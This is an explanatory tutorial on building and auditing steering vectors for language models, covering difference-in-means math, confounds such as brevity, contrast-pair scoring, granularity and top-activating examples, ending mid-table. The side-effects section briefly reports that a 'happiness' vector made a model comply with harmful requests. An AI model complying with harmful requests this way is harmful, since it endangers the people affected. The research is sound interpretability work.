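# Checking what a steering vector encodes and revising the behaviour specification behind it

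## What is a steering vector, and how can it miss its specification?

A steering vector is a direction in the internal activations of a language model. Adding it while the model generates text changes the model's behaviour without retraining or a new prompt. Researchers have built steering vectors for many traits, including truthfulness, emotional tone, conciseness and the refusal of harmful requests. Most researchers collect texts that show the wanted behaviour and texts that do not, average the model's activations on each set, and subtract one average from the other.

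Anyone who builds such a vector for a purpose also has a behaviour specification, written or unwritten, of what the steered model should do, in contrast to what, and in which situations. But the vector is computed from the examples, not the specification. If the examples of the wanted behaviour also happen to be shorter than the others, or mostly about one subject, the subtraction yields a direction that mixes the behaviour with brevity or with that subject. Sometimes the specification leaves open whether brevity is wanted, and then nobody can tell from the vector alone whether anything went wrong.

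### From text to a direction

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called activations. The model's layers revise these numbers one after another. The list often has more than a thousand entries, so one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). Early layers tend to carry grammar and local word meaning, while middle and later layers carry more abstract content.

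The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) writes the work of one layer as

h_next = h + a + f

where a comes from the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and f from the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Steering puts one more term into this sum.

To find that term, builders use contrast pairs: two inputs or responses meant to differ only in the specified behaviour. In the notation of Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, each pair has one prompt, a positive response that shows the behaviour and a negative response that does not. The model processes both, and the builder records an activation h⁺ for the positive and h⁻ for the negative at a chosen layer. Over N pairs, the difference-in-means vector is

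v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

which equals the mean of the positives minus the mean of the negatives. During generation the builder then replaces the activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where the coefficient α sets the strength. A positive α promotes the behaviour and a negative α suppresses it. Values that are too large push activations away from anything the model normally produces, and the text decays into repetition or nonsense. Many builders therefore rescale v to length one and choose α relative to the typical size of the activations.

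Researchers can also use the same vector to measure activations. The projection of an activation onto v is its dot product with v scaled to unit length, which gives how far the activation lies along that direction. If v encodes the behaviour and little else, responses that show the behaviour should have high projections and responses that lack it should have low ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles).

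The formula doesn't specify which activations to average. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) averages over every token of every response, so a response of 300 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 30. Others use a single position, such as the last token of the prompt. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied only the texts and token positions that supplied the activations, and added the vector the same way each time. Activations from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour gave an average success rate of 0.476 across three models. Averaging over the tokens of finished answers gave 0.198, even though those answers visibly contained the behaviour. A weak vector may therefore result from a poor choice of token position rather than a poor specification.

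The pairs come in two common formats, which *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) compares for models that answer questions about images. Free-form pairs consist of two written-out responses. They resemble the text the steered model will write, but they can differ in length, wording and vocabulary as well as in the behaviour. Multiple-choice pairs show the same question with the same two options and differ only in the final answer letter. That contrast is cleaner, but the vector then comes from answer letters and has to work on open-ended prose. The builder also needs to randomise which letter stands for the positive option, since otherwise the vector may encode little more than the difference between "A" and "B" (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*).

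Im and Li prove that, of all vectors one could add to the negative activations, the difference in means brings them closest, in mean squared distance, to their positive partners. This follows because the mean of a set of points minimises the average squared distance to them, and here the points are the pair differences. The result makes the difference in means look safer than it is, because the vector is optimal only relative to the chosen pairs. If every positive response is also shorter than its negative partner, the optimal vector includes whatever separates short responses from long ones, and a vector without that component would give a larger mean squared distance.

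### What a specification has to state

The running example is the specification "answer code questions with working examples rather than explanations", and all numbers attached to it are invented for illustration. This specification is a reasonable instruction to a colleague but a poor standard for judging a vector. A usable specification states the behaviour, what it is contrasted with, where it applies and what it excludes.

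The behaviour here is including code that runs and answers the question. A fragment with "your logic here" in the middle would not count.

Choosing the contrast is difficult. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes between subtracting the mean of the opposite from the target mean and subtracting the mean of a reference in which the attribute is absent. In the code case, the opposite is a prose explanation, while absence also covers a one-line "yes", a link to the documentation and a request for more detail. Subtracting explanations gives a vector that adds examples and reduces explanation, whereas subtracting a mixture of answers without examples may leave the amount of explanation roughly unchanged. The words "rather than" in the specification favour subtracting explanations, but they do not settle whether a working example followed by two sentences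 of commentary complies.

A behaviour's scope is the set of situations in which it should appear. "How do I reverse a list?" is plainly a code question. "Why do people dislike global variables?" is arguably one too, but an example might be a bad answer to it. The equation h′ = h + αv has no condition on the input, so it applies the same push to a question about code and a question about cooking. Riedler and colleagues tried to make models ask for clarification about ambiguous questions. On one of their datasets, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification in 3% of ambiguous cases with steering alone, 44% with an instruction in the prompt, and 92% with both. Across their models and datasets, though, the combination also produced clarifying questions or lists of possible answers when the original question was clear. They then trained a classifier to predict ambiguity and used its output to set the sign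 of α. The share of inputs that the models handled appropriately, which can only be computed after specifying which inputs call for the behaviour, rose from 59.0% to 77.0% on average.

Exclusions are the properties that the vector should leave alone. Two piles of answers to code questions, one with working examples and one with explanations, will probably differ in several of them:

- Length. An example may take six lines where an explanation takes four paragraphs.
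- Code formatting, such as fenced blocks, indentation and monospaced names.
- Topic. People tend to show code for questions about library functions and to explain when the question is about design.
- Tone. Explanations often sound like a patient tutor, and bare examples sound brisk.

Any of these can be a confound, a property that differs between positives and negatives but is not part of the specified behaviour. Formatting is hard to classify because working code nearly always appears in a code block, so whoever writes the specification has to decide whether the block is part of the behaviour or only accompanies it. One way to decide is to consider pseudocode in a tidy code block. If that would not count as success, formatting is a confound.

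A builder also cannot assume that generated data will keep such properties separate. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) tested prompts rather than steering vectors, and found that style attributes are correlated. Models told to be concise won only 25.6% of comparisons on perceived expertise, while models told to be detailed or expert typically gave the longer answer more than 70% of the time. A builder who asks a model to write the positive and negative responses will probably get these correlations too.

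### Why the other differences enter the vector

A short derivation shows how a confound gets in. Suppose that an activation is roughly a sum of attribute directions. Write u_k for the direction of attribute k, and let x_k be 1 if the response has that attribute and 0 if it does not. Then

h = b + Σ x_k u_k + noise

where b is a baseline that all responses share. Now average over the positives. The average of x_k is just the fraction of positives that have attribute k; call it p_k⁺. Over the negatives the fraction is p_k⁻. In the subtraction the baseline cancels, and with enough examples unrelated noise averages out. What remains is

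v = Σ (p_k⁺ − p_k⁻) u_k

Each direction's weight in the steering vector is the difference between how often its attribute occurs in the positive examples and how often it occurs in the negative ones. The weight doesn't depend on which attribute the builder intended.

For the code case, assume two attributes with orthogonal directions of length one. Working examples occur in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, since the sorting of responses is never perfect. Short answers occur in 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. The gaps are 0.8 and 0.6, so

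v = 0.8 u_example + 0.6 u_short

The length of v is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, and its cosine with the target direction u_example is 0.8. Despite this fairly high cosine, v pushes three quarters of a unit towards brevity for every unit it pushes towards examples. It is also a poor measure of whether an answer contains an example. Leaving the baseline aside, a long answer with a working example projects at 0.8 and a short explanation with no example at 0.6, so the short explanation scores almost as well as the answer that meets the specification.

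More data of the same kind will not help, because a larger sample makes the estimate of the 0.6 more precise without changing the value itself. Pairing helps only with what both members of a pair share. If both responses answer the same question, the subject of the question largely cancels, but brevity remains because it differs systematically within the pairs.

Small imbalances also add up. If the single brevity gap is replaced by ten unrelated confounds with a gap of 0.2 each, the cosine with the target is about 0.78, slightly worse than before, even though no single gap would alarm anyone inspecting the data. The example also assumes that every attribute moves activations by the same amount. In general, an attribute's weight in the vector is its gap multiplied by how strongly the model represents it, so a modest imbalance in something like programming language could outweigh a large one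 in the behaviour itself.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) produced the effect on purpose in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, sorted the instructions into five topic groups, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic group. They computed each vector as the concept's mean minus the average of all class means, which is similar but not identical to the plain difference in means. The vector from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, which limits its cosine with any direction orthogonal to topic to about 0.53. With the skewed set, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

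A simpler case comes from image generation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction built from prompts that paired young women with old men. Moving along that direction changed both the age and the gender of the person in the picture.

Layers add their outputs to the residual stream by design, but the sum at the start of the derivation also assumes that attributes add. Braun distinguishes a weak version of this assumption, in which some features correspond approximately to linear directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all do. He judges the strong version almost certainly false for current language models, and cites small-scale experiments in which different distances along one axis represented different classes rather than different amounts of one thing. Attributes may also interact.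 For example, "short" might shift the activations of a code block differently from those of a paragraph, in which case no single u_short exists.

Treating the directions as orthogonal is also a simplification. A model has to represent far more features than its activations have dimensions, and on the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, it does so with overlapping directions. Overlap makes cosines harder to interpret. Suppose u_example and u_short had a cosine of 0.3. The same data would then give a vector with a cosine of 0.86 to the target, which looks like an improvement, but its cosine to brevity would also rise, to 0.74. Even a vector that pointed exactly along u_example would have a cosine of 0.3 to brevity.

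The vector still depends on its data, because the subtraction returns the average difference between the two sets whether or not attributes add linearly. We need to assume they do only when we describe that difference as 0.8 of one attribute and 0.6 of another.

### Too narrow, too broad, or dominated by a confound

A vector is too narrow when it produces the specified behaviour in only part of the specified scope. If all the contrast pairs concern Python lists, the vector may bring out examples for Python and do nothing for shell scripts. Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 multiple-choice datasets with two older chat models. The vectors often still worked when the system and user prompts changed, but for several concepts they did not. Even with unchanged prompts, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs in several datasets, and averaging over a dataset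 hides this. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, link such failures to contrast pairs whose differences point in inconsistent directions.

A vector is too broad when it produces the behaviour but also affects situations or behaviours that the specification leaves out. This is common enough to expect by default. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and had another language model score the output on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. About 64% of the variance came from a single trade-off between elaboration, which included initiative and depth of explanation, and terseness. A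 vector that swaps explanations for code examples is likely to have a large component along that trade-off. Response length alone explained at most 19% of the side effects. Some side effects are more serious than a change of style. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite earlier findings that a "happiness" vector made a model comply with harmful requests, and that steering towards awareness of gender bias made age bias worse.

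The remaining mismatch is domination by a confound, where most of what the vector encodes lies outside the specification. Suppose the code answers had been sorted less carefully, with examples in 70% of positives and 30% of negatives, and short answers in 90% and 10%. The vector would be 0.4 u_example + 0.8 u_short, with a cosine of 0.45 to the target and 0.89 to brevity, so it would mainly encode brevity despite its name. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) analyses a similar case in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A builder might subtract the model's failures from its successes to isolate sound reasoning. If the failures cluster under one of the two labels, the result is approximately the difference between the labels, and adding it may simply make the model favour one answer.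 The score would still rise on test questions where that answer is usually right.

The difference between too broad and dominated is one of degree, and a vector can also be too narrow and too broad at once. The 0.8/0.6 vector would be too broad rather than dominated, because examples are still its largest component, but it is a mismatch only if the specification excludes brevity. If the author would have welcomed shorter answers but never said so, the specification needs revising.

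The checks are ordered from least to most work. Before trusting the vector, the builder examines the contrast data. The builder then reads the top-activating examples, which are the texts in a large corpus with the highest projections onto the vector, and examines the projections of held-out responses, which were not used to build or tune it. The next steps are to subtract suspected confounds from the vector and compare the results, search for components that nobody suspected, and steer the model under changed conditions. Steering comes late because it takes the most work (Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 generations per model), but geometric comparisons can't replace it. In their data, similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. It makes sense to decide whether to revise the data, the vector or the specification only after all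 these checks.

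## Do the contrast pairs isolate one behaviour?

A builder can check the contrast pairs before steering anything. Scoring the texts shows whether the positive examples contain the behaviour. Comparing the activations shows whether the pairs give similar directions and, if they don't, whether the variation is random or depends on the question asked.

### Scoring the responses

Builders often produce positives by instructing a model to behave in a certain way, but models do not always comply. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, checked for this when they built vectors for 240 character traits such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair demanding the trait and the other its opposite. The target model answered questions under both. A language model judge with a written rubric scored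 every response from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present). Lu and colleagues kept a trait if at least ten prompt pairs had scores that differed by at least 50 points, presumably meaning pairs of responses, since each trait had only five pairs of system prompts.

This threshold is low. Five prompt pairs and 240 questions would give 1,200 matched responses for a trait, so ten is less than 1%. The later analysis lists 239 dimensions for one model and 240 for the other two, which suggests that at most one trait failed. The filter catches a trait that the model cannot or will not perform, but a trait can pass even if many of its positive responses don't show it. For character roles such as "bard", Lu and colleagues were stricter and discarded each response that the judge found out of character. Anyone building a single vector should probably filter individual responses too.

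Suppose a builder crosses five pairs of instructions with 100 questions to make 500 pairs for the code specification (all numbers in this example are invented). The builder runs the code and finds that 430 of the positives and 60 of the negatives contain a working example. Dropping every pair whose positive lacks a working example or whose negative contains one removes the mislabelled cases, but it can make a confound worse. If the failed positives were mostly long explanations, dropping them lowers the average length of the positives. The builder has to score the filtered responses again for length, formatting, topic and tone to see whether any gap between positives and negatives has widened.

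Judges also differ in how generously they score. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, a study of steering with a single vector, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge the same 88,000 responses. The judges mostly agreed on which steering settings produced more of the requested concept, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.94, but their average scores for showing the concept were 59, 48 and 40. A cut-off of 50 points therefore means little until the builder has compared the judge's scores with some hand-labelled responses.

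Positive examples can also show the behaviour and still be poor data. When Robertson and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 27B to be apathetic, its answers averaged 82 for apathy but only 46 for coherence. Its self-deprecating answers averaged 89 for self-deprecation and 48 for coherence. Sixteen of the twenty concepts scored above 75 for coherence, so prompting doesn't usually make the model this incoherent. A vector built from the apathetic answers may well encode confusion along with apathy.

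### Agreement and stability

Each contrast pair gives one difference vector, h⁺ − h⁻, and the cosine between two such vectors measures how closely the two pairs agree. Braun and colleagues ranked 36 multiple-choice datasets by how well steering worked on Llama 2 7B Chat. The individual differences lay fairly close to their mean in the six best datasets but were scattered in the six worst, where some were orthogonal to the mean.

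Pairs that barely agree can still give a stable mean. Scale every difference vector to length one, and let c be the average cosine between two of them. The mean of n such vectors then has an expected squared length of

c + (1 − c)/n

where c comes from what the pairs share and (1 − c)/n is leftover noise. The cosine between this mean and the one that unlimited data of the same kind would give is therefore about

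√( c / (c + (1 − c)/n) )

When the average cosine between two pairs' difference vectors is c = 0.05, the vectors are nearly orthogonal to one another. Even so, the mean of 100 of them has a cosine of 0.92 with the mean that unlimited pairs would give, and the mean of 500 has a cosine of 0.98.

Braun measured this on the same 36 datasets. For each one he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, drew 25 random subsets at each of several sizes from 15 to 150 pairs, and took the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. Most datasets passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the subsets were drawn from the reference pairs, so a subset of 150 makes up 30% of its own reference. Comparing two non-overlapping random halves avoids this problem.

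His thesis also contains enough data for a rough estimate of c. In the most steerable datasets, the difference vectors were on average about twice as long as their mean. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, these ratios imply a c of about 0.25 for the most steerable datasets and at most about 0.06 for the least. At c = 0.06 the formula gives 0.93 for 100 pairs and 0.95 for 150, in line with his curves. A few hundred pairs can therefore be enough to determine a vector's direction, even when the vector describes hardly any of those pairs well.

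Stability measures whether more pairs of the same kind would change the vector, not what the vector encodes, and a consistent confound increases it. When Braun put an instruction before each question telling the model to show or avoid the behaviour, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets, but steering became no more reliable. A likely explanation is that all the positives shared one instruction and all the negatives another, so every difference vector contained the same difference between the two instructions. In the code data, a difference in length shared by every pair would raise the agreement score in the same way.

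The instruction prompts were one of seven prompt types that Braun and colleagues compared. The types were different combinations of an answer already filled in, an instruction, and five worked examples. Vectors built from the same questions but different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. All seven types steered in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best. With every type, 29% to 43% of test inputs moved the wrong way. Datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy with the others, which Braun takes as evidence that reliability depends on how the model represents the behaviour rather than on the wording. Braun acknowledges that all the tests used the filled-in format, which may favour vectors built in that format.

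A low cosine similarity between two vectors for the same specification does not show that either is wrong. Agreement scores are comparable only between sets of pairs in the same format, because prompts with instructions raised agreement without improving the steering.

Braun and colleagues also measured how well the positives and negatives separate along the vector. Their index, d′, is the distance between the two average projections divided by the typical spread within each set. Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer. Braun then fitted classifiers to the same activations and found directions that separated the two sets completely, even for datasets where steering worked poorly. But with 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, some direction will separate almost any labelling of the points, including a random one, so complete separation would be informative only on responses that the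 classifier had not seen.

### Granularity: does the direction depend on the question?

A low average cosine can occur because the difference vectors vary at random, or because they align within each question but point in different directions across questions. Robertson and colleagues distinguish these cases by crossing prompts with questions. A language model wrote five prompt pairs and 100 questions for each of 20 concepts. The target model answered every question under every prompt, giving 500 difference vectors per concept at each layer.

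From 500 vectors one can form 124,750 combinations of two. In 1,000 of these, both vectors come from the same question and differ only in the prompt pair. Call the average cosine over those 1,000 γ, and the average over all 124,750 A. Granularity is the ratio

G = γ / A

A value well above 1 means that vectors from the same question resemble each other more than vectors in general do. Robertson and colleagues compute this value from activations at the last token of the prompt and average it over layers. For steering, they use a different vector, averaged over the response tokens.

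A value near 1 need not mean that the direction is stable everywhere, although they read it that way. If the pairs disagree at random, γ and A are both low, but their ratio is still about 1. Differences between prompt pairs also distort the ratio. The vectors behind γ always come from different prompt pairs, whereas about a fifth of all the combinations share a prompt pair. If the wording of the prompts matters a lot, A rises relative to γ, and G can fall below 1 or hide a real rotation. Splitting the combinations into three groups makes this visible. The values below are invented for the code specification.

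| Pattern in the pairs | Same question, different prompts | Same prompts, different questions | Both different | All combinations (A) | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Random disagreement | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Direction changes with the question | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Prompt pairs disagree | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
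| Question and prompt both matter | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Three of the five patterns have a granularity of 1.00, but only one of those three is a good result. The builder therefore needs the separate averages as well as the ratio.

Robertson and colleagues found granularity values from 0.73 to 1.30 across three models, and higher granularity went with worse steering. They searched up to 50 combinations of layer and strength for the best score, which is the average of a judge's ratings for concept and coherence. Granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best score found. Concepts with higher granularity also needed more tries to come within 5% of that score, with a correlation of 0.44 in the abstract and 0.37 in the body of the paper, where it is calculated from ranks instead of raw values. These correlations are moderate, and differences between the models may account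 for part of them, since Gemma 3 27B had both the lowest average granularity and the highest average score.

They also divided the variation in direction into parts. Questions accounted for 42% of it, prompt pairs for 16%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 42%. Purely random vectors would put about 20% of the variation into questions and 1% into prompt pairs, because the grid has 100 questions and only five prompt pairs. The questions' share is therefore about twice what chance would give, which is a substantial effect but a smaller one than 42% suggests. Each combination had only one response, so the share from combinations cannot be separated from noise.

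### Does high granularity mean several behaviours?

If the direction changes with the question, the specification may cover several behaviours. "Answer code questions with working examples" could mean writing a short snippet for questions about a library function, repairing the user's own code for questions about an error, and sketching a small program for questions about design. A model might represent these behaviours differently, and the average of their directions might steer none of them well. Tan and colleagues raised a similar possibility for behaviours they could not steer. They also suggested that the data might be poor or insufficient, or that no single direction might represent the behaviour.

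This reading of granularity is an inference, and some of the evidence goes against it. The concepts with the highest values tend to be narrow, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge or filling answers with numbers, and it is hard to see either as several behaviours. Broad concepts such as hallucinating (confidently inventing facts) had some of the lowest values. Perhaps a narrow concept has to be expressed differently for each subject, so that adding numbers to a recipe differs from adding them to a history lesson. For eight concepts, Robertson and colleagues also extracted the main direction along which the answers to different questions varied. This direction was nearly orthogonal to the concept vector, and steering with it lowered the score by 18.8 points on average. That looks more like a difference between subjects than a difference between two versions of one behaviour.

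A builder can test the inference by grouping the questions according to the situations in the specification and computing one vector per group. Suppose the two halves of the library questions give similar vectors, as do the two halves of the error-message questions, but the library and error-message vectors have a cosine of only 0.3 with each other. The specification may well be the problem, and the builder can check by reading the responses in both groups to see whether "working example" means the same thing in each. If the vectors differ as much within a group as between groups, splitting the specification would not help.

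### Noise that better construction can remove

Robertson and colleagues present granularity as part of a workflow called GRACE (Granularity- and Representation-Aware Concept Engineering). The workflow also covers three difficulties that come from how the builder constructs or applies the vector and have little to do with the behaviour.

A few very long difference vectors can dominate the mean. Scaling every difference to length one before averaging prevents this. On Gemma 3 27B, scaling improved 12 of the 20 concepts and made none of the others worse by more than a point. The Golden Gate concept gained most, 6.5 points, because a small number of its difference vectors were about ten times as long as the rest. The spread of lengths predicted how much scaling helped on this model but not on the other two.

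Some prompt pairs may also give a different direction from the rest. GRACE computes an average direction for each of five prompt pairs and keeps the largest group whose pairwise cosines exceed 0.7. This improved results for the hallucinating concept by 3.2 points on Gemma 2 2B but worsened them on Gemma 3 27B. The cosines don't predict which will happen, so GRACE does ten trial runs with steering before accepting the smaller set. It accepted the smaller set in 6 of 60 cases. A builder should read the excluded prompts before discarding them. If four prompts for the code specification are requests for runnable code and the fifth says "skip the theory", the fifth is probably a request for brevity. But most of the prompts can also share a confound, and then the grouping keeps those and discards the ones that capture the intended behaviour.

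GRACE finds that layers where the difference vectors agree at the end of the prompt tend to be good for steering. Restricting the search to the 15 best-aligned layers cut the number of tries by about 40%. For some concepts, however, agreement at the end of the prompt is only weakly related to agreement in the responses. GRACE calls this representational fragmentation and searches the best layers from both. Fragmentation was flagged in 21 of 60 cases, mostly with small effects, but in one of them the wider search recovered 9 points.

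None of these remedies helped much with concepts of high granularity. Reweighting the prompts to reduce their disagreement barely changed the vector, which kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Once the builder has dealt with outlying lengths and stray prompts, collecting more wordings of the same instruction is unlikely to help.

### Balanced data can still mislead

Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that balancing a confound, so that it occurs equally often in positives and negatives, is not enough to guard against it. For each test input in their 40 datasets, they subtracted the model's score for the negative answer from its score for the positive one. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line through the results. They call the slope of that line steerability, and a negative slope means that the vector pushes the model the wrong way.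 In the datasets where nearly half the inputs had negative slopes, the slopes often formed two clusters, sometimes one on each side of zero.

Part of this split came from the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter, or which of "Yes" and "No", stood for the positive option, but the slope still depended on that assignment. In some datasets this explained much of the variation between inputs. No single correction would have worked for every dataset, because steering worked better with "B" as the positive answer on a dataset about accepting changes to the model's goals, and with "A" on one about the model's self-awareness.

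Balancing fails here because it only affects the average. The difference vector for a pair contains the behaviour plus the step from "B" to "A" when the positive answer is "A", and the behaviour minus that step when it is "B". With equal numbers of each, the steps cancel if they are the same size and the model represents the behaviour the same way beside either letter. Even then, the vector may act more strongly on one kind of input than the other, so an attribute that is absent from the vector can still determine where it works.

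Later work changes the interpretation more than the findings. Braun treats the answer-letter effect as one case of disagreement among difference vectors, though he notes that his evidence is correlational. Robertson and colleagues suggest that many reported failures reflect a poor choice of layer and strength, since earlier studies, including the one by Braun and colleagues, used one layer for every behaviour. This can explain some weak results, although 13 of their 20 best settings on Gemma 3 27B fell between layers 28 and 31. Poor settings do less to explain why the same vector at the same layer helps one input and harms another. Robertson and colleagues average their scores over 100 questions, which would hide such reversals.

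When the builder has balanced an attribute, dividing the pairs by that attribute and computing a vector from each part is a more useful check than the overall count. In the code data, the builder might make half the working examples shorter than their explanations and half longer. Suppose two random halves of the data give vectors with a cosine of 0.93, while the "shorter" and "longer" halves give 0.40. The "shorter" and "longer" halves then give different directions even though the counts are balanced, and a vector built from both may steer well only where answers are already short.

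## What do the top-activating examples show?

Contrast pairs can agree because they share a confound. To find out what else a vector responds to, a builder can read its top-activating examples. These come from a corpus that was not used to build the vector, so they may share properties that nobody thought to score in the contrast data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls reading such examples the simplest way to explain what activates part of a network.

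### The procedure

1. Collect texts of several kinds, remove duplicates and put them all in the same format. For the code specification, these might be forum answers, documentation, chat logs and some text unrelated to programming.
2. Run each text through the unsteered model. Record activations at the vector's layer, from the same kind of token position that supplied the vector.
3. Project the activations onto the vector and rank the texts.
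4. Read the texts at both ends of the ranking and a random sample from the middle.
5. Write down what seems to distinguish the high texts from the rest, then test that description on new texts.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* for 171 emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built the vectors from short stories the model wrote about characters feeling each emotion, then searched separate collections of documents and chat transcripts. The snippets with the strongest projections illustrated the right emotions. Using separate data matters because a ranking of the original stories could just reflect whatever those stories had in common. Even so, Sofroniew and colleagues think some confounds from the stories probably remain in the vectors.

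The lowest-ranked texts are informative because the vector is a difference. For a vector meant to encode "working examples rather than explanations", they should be explanations without code. If they are instead long texts on unrelated topics, the vector may encode length.

Examples from the middle of the activation range can reveal properties that the top examples don't show. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes an image model whose known bias was apparent in images from the middle of the range but not in the most strongly activating ones. Which examples are more useful depends on the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tested written descriptions of features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions.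 For one feature, a description based on examples from the whole range identified activating texts with 93% accuracy, compared with 74% for a description based on top examples. For a feature related to food, top examples gave 89% and randomly sampled ones 54%.

### Ranking tokens or whole responses

Ranking responses requires one number for each, but a response of 200 tokens has 200 projections. Using the largest projection helps to locate something local, such as the start of a code block. Using the average suits properties of the whole response, such as its tone or the balance between code and explanation.

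Response length distorts these rankings differently. Suppose each token's projection were independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest projection would average about 1.5 in a response of 10 tokens and 3.2 in a response of 1,000, so long responses would fill the top of a strongest-token ranking. The average projection would have a standard deviation of 0.32 for the short response and 0.03 for the long one, so short responses would fill both ends of a ranking by average. Tokens in real text are not independent, which weakens both effects but doesn't remove them.

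Cutting the corpus into windows of equal length avoids this. For example, *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searches windows of 64 tokens. But windows hide the length of the whole response, so a builder who suspects that the vector encodes brevity should keep responses whole, rank them within bands of similar length, and compare the bands.

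Repeated text is a particular problem in code because many files share licence headers and boilerplate. In samples that De Schamphelaere and colleagues drew from public sources, 10% of shell passages and 6% of Python passages recurred word for word in other documents from the same source, compared with 0.4% of English web passages. If one such passage has a high projection, its copies can fill most of the top of the list and look like a pattern. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) removes texts that are identical apart from whitespace. This would miss a header shared by otherwise different files, so the builder should also allow each repeated passage only one place in the list.

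The size of an activation matters too, because a projection is the activation's length (its norm) multiplied by its cosine with the vector. An activation with norm 100 and cosine 0.3 has a projection of 30 and outranks one with norm 40 and cosine 0.6, whose projection is 24. The first token of a text often has an exceptionally large norm, so it is sensible to leave that token out. Ranking by cosine removes the effect of the norm, but activations also share a large common component that affects cosines. De Schamphelaere and colleagues subtract the corpus mean before comparing texts with a target activation. This would not change a ranking by projection, because it would shift every projection by the same amount. If the projection and cosine rankings put different texts at the top, the builder should read both sets.

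### Terse replies in the code example

Suppose a builder ranks 20,000 replies by their average projection onto the code vector (the numbers in this example are invented). The top 100 contain 48 one-line shell commands, 31 terse replies without code, such as "Yes, since version 3.9", and 21 replies of other kinds. None is a long working program, although the corpus contains 900 such programs.

The shell commands are both short and working examples, so they are weak evidence of which property the vector encodes. With the earlier vector, 0.8 u_example + 0.6 u_short, a short working example would have a projection of 1.4 and top the ranking. The terse replies without code and the long programs are more informative, because each has only one of the two properties.

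Whether 31 terse replies in the top 100 is a lot depends on how common terse replies are in the corpus. If they make up 12% of the corpus, they are about two and a half times as frequent in the top 100. The averaging effect described above could produce some of this excess, but it should also put extra terse replies at the bottom. If only four of the bottom 100 are terse, averaging is unlikely to be the main cause.

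The vector may still encode something other than brevity. Terse replies and shell commands may share a brisk tone, or both may lack the greetings and caveats that longer answers have. The preceding question may also affect the reply's activations. For example, "Yes, since version 3.9" might rank high because the user had just pasted in some code. The builder should read the replies together with their questions, and treat brevity as a hypothesis to test on held-out responses that vary length and code separately.

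### One BERT neuron, three apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how convincing a wrong reading can be. They passed 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT, an older language model that represents text rather than writing it, and recorded one 768-number activation per sentence from the final layer. They then ranked the sentences by one of those numbers, or neurons, which is the same as projecting onto a direction with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else.

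The top-activating sentences for neuron 221 from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described characters taking out or handing over objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who read only one of these lists could have settled on a clear but mistaken interpretation.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in each of 87 sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top-activating sentences for a neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

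| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
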